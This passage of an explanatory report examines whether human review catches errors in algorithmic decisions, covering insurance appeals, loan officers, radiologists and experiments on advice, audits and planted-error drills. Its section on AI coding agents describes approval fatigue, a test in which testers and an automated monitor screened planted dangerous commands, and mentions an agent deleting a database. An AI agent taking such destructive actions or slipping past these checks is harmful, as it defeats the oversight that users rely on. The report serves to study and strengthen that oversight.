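Suppose an appeal takes three hours of staff time and costs a clinic $120. With the 80.7 percent chance of winning in Medicare Advantage, the clinic can expect to gain financially from appealing only if the denial is worth more than about $150. With the 28.7 percent chance in traditional Medicare in 2022, the threshold is about $420. Below these amounts, even a clinic that is certain the treatment was necessary may not appeal, although the patient may have much more at stake.

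A person who does appeal needs evidence. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering jobs, credit, housing, benefits and other areas. Inaccessible evidence was the main barrier in 126 of them (75 percent). A person who learns only that their risk score was 0.73 can't check the data behind it, compare it with other people's scores or test whether a correction would change it. In just 7 percent of the cases, the main barrier was that people did not know why the decision had been made.

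People who obtained at least some of the evidence won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Better explanations made no visible difference. Among people with evidence, about 94 percent won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

This is useful evidence about lawsuits, but it doesn't prove that access to evidence wins them. Stewart points out that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, that judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and that some people drop their claims once they see the evidence. A single researcher also classified every case. The category of "inaccessible evidence" must be fairly broad, because even if it includes all 28 of the 168 cases without access, it also includes at least 98 in which people had full or partial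 access. In many of those 98, the problem may have been the time and money needed to get the evidence.

Money seems to help in obtaining evidence. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained it in all 85 of their finished cases. In one case in the study, the American employment regulator used many applicants' results to show that iTutorGroup's hiring software was rejecting people over 55, a pattern that a single applicant could not have seen from one refusal. The company settled for $365,000.

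The only people who won without evidence were Californians whom the state had locked out of their unemployment benefits on suspicion of fraud. Public anger and pressure from legislators ended the lockouts in 2021.

### Do successful appeals change the system?

KFF's figures show no sign that losing appeals has led Medicare Advantage insurers to make better first decisions. Insurers lost more than 80 percent of appeals in every year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent. If insurers had stopped issuing the kinds of denial they kept losing on appeal, the reversal rate should probably have fallen. This is only weak evidence, because doctors may forget to include the same documents every year, and an insurer that corrects one mistake may start making another.

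Insurers may have little financial reason to correct a faulty rule after losing appeals. In the opening example, the insurer wrongly refused 200 treatments and had to pay for only 16 after appeals. Correcting its rule would mean paying for all 200. Staff who hear appeals may also lack the power to change a faulty rule, like the loan officer who has no say over SCHUFA's points.

Outside pressure has worked faster than appeals at WISeR. Hanson reports that CMS sent warnings to four of the six contractors within three months of the launch, demanded a corrective plan from the Ohio contractor and threatened to withhold its payments. CMS was responding to complaints and missed deadlines, and it acted long before many appeals could have finished. Congress could end the programme, since the law that funds it runs out on 11 December 2026.

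The most useful missing information is how many unappealed denials are wrong. CMS could estimate this by having independent clinicians review the patients' full records for a random sample of these denials. For the 2024 Medicare Advantage denials, conclusions about appeals would differ greatly depending on the result. The table assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake and that every denial upheld on appeal was right.

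| Wrong denials among those nobody appealed | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 million | 68% |
| 20% | 0.73 million | 34% |
| 50% | 1.81 million | 17% |

The sample does not need to be large. If clinicians checked 400 unappealed denials and found 20 percent of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. They should record denials that were wrong on the documents the insurer had, which are the insurer's mistakes, separately from those that were wrong only in light of the full record, which may not be.

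To learn whether AI is responsible for the errors, CMS would also need to know what the software recommended in each case and what the reviewer saw. Even with that information, a higher error rate wouldn't prove that the software caused the errors, because insurers may use AI on harder requests. An insurer could test this by showing reviewers the AI's recommendation for a random half of similar requests, then having the same clinicians check the decisions in both halves without knowing which ones were made with the recommendation.

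Showing whether appeals improve the system requires a different record. For each reversal, the institution would note the reason, any rule or data source it changed as a result, and how many earlier refusals it reopened on the same ground. Regulators could then check whether refusals on that ground became rarer. CMS is testing the collection of more detailed data on plans' denials by service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, which would make that check easier. Regulators would still have to find out what happened to the people who never appealed.

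## Can review be designed to work?

People who agree that reviewers miss too many errors may disagree about why. Those who want a reviewer with real authority tend to blame the design. In their view, a bank that shows its officers the recommendation first and gives them two minutes per file has done little to make review work. Green thinks the task itself is close to impossible and would make the institution prove otherwise. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, software, and people assisted by software. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles, so good combinations exist, but an institution can't assume it will get one by default.

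### Judging before seeing the output

If a loan officer has to record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, the recommendation can't affect how they read the file. The bank also learns what its officers would have decided without the software.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of order effect, in which 312 people made numerical estimates. They saw an anchor, a number that tends to pull estimates toward it, either before or after the relevant information. On average, their estimates got 51 percent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68 percent when it came last. The anchor was not AI advice, but *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which people likewise followed algorithmic recommendations more when they saw them before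 making a provisional judgment.

Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's are less influenced by it, but they are still influenced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about halfway toward the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as good as the pathologist, so this doesn't prove that they deferred too much.

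Giving a first answer can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 percent, after allowing for which answer was right. This can help reviewers who are right keep their answer, but it can also keep confidently wrong reviewers from accepting a correction. The study had only 27 participants, so the result is tentative.

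### Withholding the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a model to explain why a recommendation can do harm even if it is informative and the reviewer understands it. They treat the recommendation as a default, meaning that a mistake is worse for the reviewer if it goes against the recommendation, as in Albright's model of bail judges.

Let *G* be the cost of turning away a good borrower, *B* the cost of a bad loan, and Δ the extra penalty an officer expects if a borrower defaults after the officer approved the loan against advice. When the system recommends refusal, the officer approves only if

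risk of default ≤ *G* / (*G* + *B* + Δ)

With the bank's figures of €1,000 for *G* and €4,000 for *B*, and no penalty, the limit is 20 percent. If the penalty feels to the officer like losing another €5,000, the limit falls to 10 percent. If the officer then puts an applicant's risk at 15 percent, approval would cost the bank €600 on average and refusal €850, so the bank would do better to approve the loan. But to the officer, approval feels like an expected loss of €1,350, which is more than the €850 for refusal, so the officer refuses the loan.

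One remedy is to recommend refusal less often. Another is to give no recommendation where the system's estimate is least certain. Suppose the system estimates a risk of 22 percent, just above the limit, for a group of applicants. After phoning their employers, the officer can tell that the risk is 14 percent for half of them and 30 percent for the other half. If the system recommends refusal, the officer refuses them all, because even 14 percent is above 10 percent, and the bank loses an average of €780 per applicant. If the system gives no recommendation, the officer approves the first half and refuses the second, and the average loss falls to €630.

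Hiding the score also has a drawback, because the officer no longer knows whether the system put an applicant at 18 or 22 percent. For an officer who felt no penalty, hiding it could only make decisions worse. The model also assumes that the bank and the officer agree on how serious mistakes are. If officers are more lenient than the bank wants, the pressure to follow a recommendation may improve their decisions.

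In the November 2026 version of their second paper, McLaughlin and Spiess describe an online hiring game that tested different kinds of advice. Each of 1,083 participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants were told which job the applicant wanted, and the software had the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of only the job or only the personality type would have been right 76 percent of the time.

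| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The software's best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but silent on unclear personality types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Advice worked out for sales and communications only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but silent on unclear personality types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Withholding advice on some people helped when the software gave its plain predictions. But the best result came from software that advised on everyone and calculated its advice as if there were no engineers, because participants already knew to hire engineers. Participants overrode this advice more often than the plain predictions and made better decisions. This is another reason not to judge a review by its override rate. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

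The game made this unusually easy because participants had a chart showing how job and personality type determined who was good. A bank doesn't know in advance what its officers will find out on the telephone. Even with the chart, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got a question about their own software wrong, and most of the results for them were too noisy to show anything.

Other evidence supports withholding bad advice, if the system can identify it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. The earlier study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller benefit, since hiding doubtful predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

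An AI's silence can also change how people treat its later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For some, the AI gave no advice on two of the early decisions, and the instructions said it would advise only when this seemed useful. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, acceptance rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among the rest it went from 73 to 68 percent, a drop that chance could explain. The researchers had chosen the silent decisions at random and all the advice was sound, so better advice does not explain the skilled group's rise. Wolczynski and colleagues think silence spared these people the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own. This could help where experts ignore sound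 advice, but a bank whose officers already agree too readily would not want to make them more receptive.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A bank can also stop asking officers to check files on which the software is probably right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. A bank may therefore gain more from choosing which files officers review than from choosing what information to show them.

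The best division of work between people and AI depends on what people's time costs. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used assessments by 159 radiologists of 324 chest X-rays. For each image, a program chose the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. When radiologists' time was free, choosing this way improved the score slightly, by about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As their time became more expensive, the program chose the AI alone more often.

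Sorting files by confidence misses errors in results that the software rates with high confidence, such as the score of 516 based on a false default. To find such errors, the bank also has to check some files that look clear.

### Reasons, training and feedback

One remedy mentioned earlier is to require written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. This seems not to have been tested directly, but related measures have worked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. People found the most effective measures the most frustrating. If a bank introduces such measures without allowing extra time, its officers will probably look for shortcuts.

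Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 80 to 20 percent. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent, so even they got most of these cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced trainees also resisted wrong estimates much better, but that study had only 20 participants and used written cases instead of images.

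Reviewers who know their subject may still not know how the software fails. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise on deliberately wrong AI advice and make their own assessment first. This seems better than a lecture on automation bias, though a recommendation doesn't show that the training works. Practice without useful feedback may achieve little. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

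Loan officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so the bank could tell them each month which of their decisions a careful second review had changed. It could also reward them for correct decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake overrode the AI's advice more often and gave more accurate answers.

### Planted errors and random audits

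The planted-error experiment proposed earlier for a bank could become routine. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests secretly putting mistakes into an AI's output to see who catches them, much like the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. Someone who misses a mistake gets a warning, then a course if they keep missing them. If many people miss the mistakes, the organisation changes the process or removes the AI.

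Drills are still a proposal, and no trial has shown that they improve detection. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff may become anxious about tricks, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. An unannounced drill in live work gives the most realistic result, but a missed mistake could harm someone. Lenders can avoid that harm by using copies of old files, but an emergency room may have no safe time for a drill.

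Drills measure whether reviewers catch planted errors. A random audit can find errors nobody thought to plant, including those in decisions that no officer saw and nobody appealed. Suppose the bank picks 25 of its 250 automatic refusals at random each month and spends 45 minutes checking the records for each with the applicant, about 19 hours of work in total. If 12 of the 300 refusals it checks in a year are wrong, the error rate is 4 percent, give or take 2 percentage points, and around 120 of the year's 3,000 automatic refusals were probably mistakes. The bank can then search the other refusals for the same faults.

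*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) goes further, proposing that a second AI score every output for how well it fits the institution's policy and the evidence. The institution would log these scores along with reviewers' overrides to spot patterns of weak decisions before anyone reported harm. The paper includes a plan for testing this but doesn't yet show that the scores predict bad outcomes. It also acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular. Random audits by people would be a good check on the scores.

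### Five hundred files a day

Most of these remedies take time. If one person must review 500 outputs in an eight-hour day without breaks, each output gets 57.6 seconds. That is too little time to read a loan file, let alone record a first judgment and write down a reason. At five minutes per file, the reviewer could read 96 a day, and reading all 500 in a day would take more than five people.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans after a US hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the number of scans each radiologist read per month had nearly doubled. Time per diagnosis and patient mortality stayed about the same. This is reassuring, but mortality is a blunt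 measure of missed or falsely identified clots, and the fall in rejections could reflect justified trust, a better AI or less checking. Radiologists also varied widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all.

A bank that was honest about what one reviewer can do with 500 files would not have every file reviewed. The reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the 76 least certain files and on each of 20 chosen at random from the rest. The software would decide the other 404 alone, and the bank would have to admit this. Those applicants would lose a 58-second review that was probably worth very little, but they could more easily rely on laws that give people a right to contest solely automated decisions.

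### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents make the volume problem worse because they carry out a task as a long series of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

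Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on approvals, rejections and sessions without prompts. The figures on experience come from an earlier Anthropic study, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* and jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

| What users do | How often |
|---|---|
| Approve a single action when asked | 97% of requests |
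| Reject a plan that the agent presents | 39% of plans |
| Start with permission prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% after some 750 sessions |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

Most commands are harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped checking. The contrast with plans, which users reject 39 percent of the time, is more informative because it suggests that users read them. A plan comes up once, before the work begins, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. The 39 percent isn't an error rate, though, since users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

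Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Interrupting works well when the user can undo the mistake, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

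Anthropic also planted errors in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode, which screens each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve each action would have stopped 89.6 percent.

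This test is some of the clearest evidence on review at high volume, but it has two gaps. The testers worked in an artificial project, where a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the check or the testers blocked in this test, so the results don't show how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

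### Testing the review before launch

The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, asked lawmakers to require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. Under this requirement, nobody could use a system in its current form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. Green similarly demands evidence before launch. Neither proposal sets a pass mark, so an institution could call almost any result a success.

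A bank could run such a test with 20 officers, each reviewing 100 copies of old files at the speed the job will require. Ten of each officer's files would include a wrong output from the system. Another 20 officers would decide the same files without the system. The marks and results below are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark, fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | Clearly above 50% | 120 of 200 (60%, give or take 7 points) |
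| Right outputs changed | Clearly below 3% | 36 of 1,800 (2%, give or take 0.6 points) |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Fewer than officers alone and fewer than the system alone | 58, against 80 and 100 |

This bank passes, though narrowly, because officers differ from one another and the true margins are somewhat wider than the table suggests.

The staff time such tests take is the weaker objection to them, at least for a bank. At five minutes per file, both groups together would need about 333 hours, roughly two months' work for one person. A small council that makes a few dozen hardship loans a year could not justify that, but several councils using the same software could share a test. They would need similar working conditions, because a result at five minutes per file doesn't apply to an office that allows one minute. For the same reason, a vendor can't run the test once for all its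 customers.

The test's artificial conditions are a more serious problem, and they can distort the result in either direction. Officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and one wrong output in ten keeps them more alert than one in a hundred would. But they may also care less when no real applicant is waiting. Behaviour also changes after launch, as the radiologists' falling rejection rate shows. A pass should therefore expire, and drills during ordinary work should check whether officers still meet the standard.

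If the officers fail, the bank must choose whether to drop the system or the review. Suppose they correct only 14 percent of wrong outputs, about the share Anthropic's testers caught, and still change 2 percent of right ones. That would leave 104 wrong decisions per 1,000, more than the system makes alone. Officers working without the system make 80, so the bank should keep them and not buy the system. If officers alone made 120, the system alone would make the fewest errors, and the bank would need to put the money for review into audits and a working way to contest refusals.
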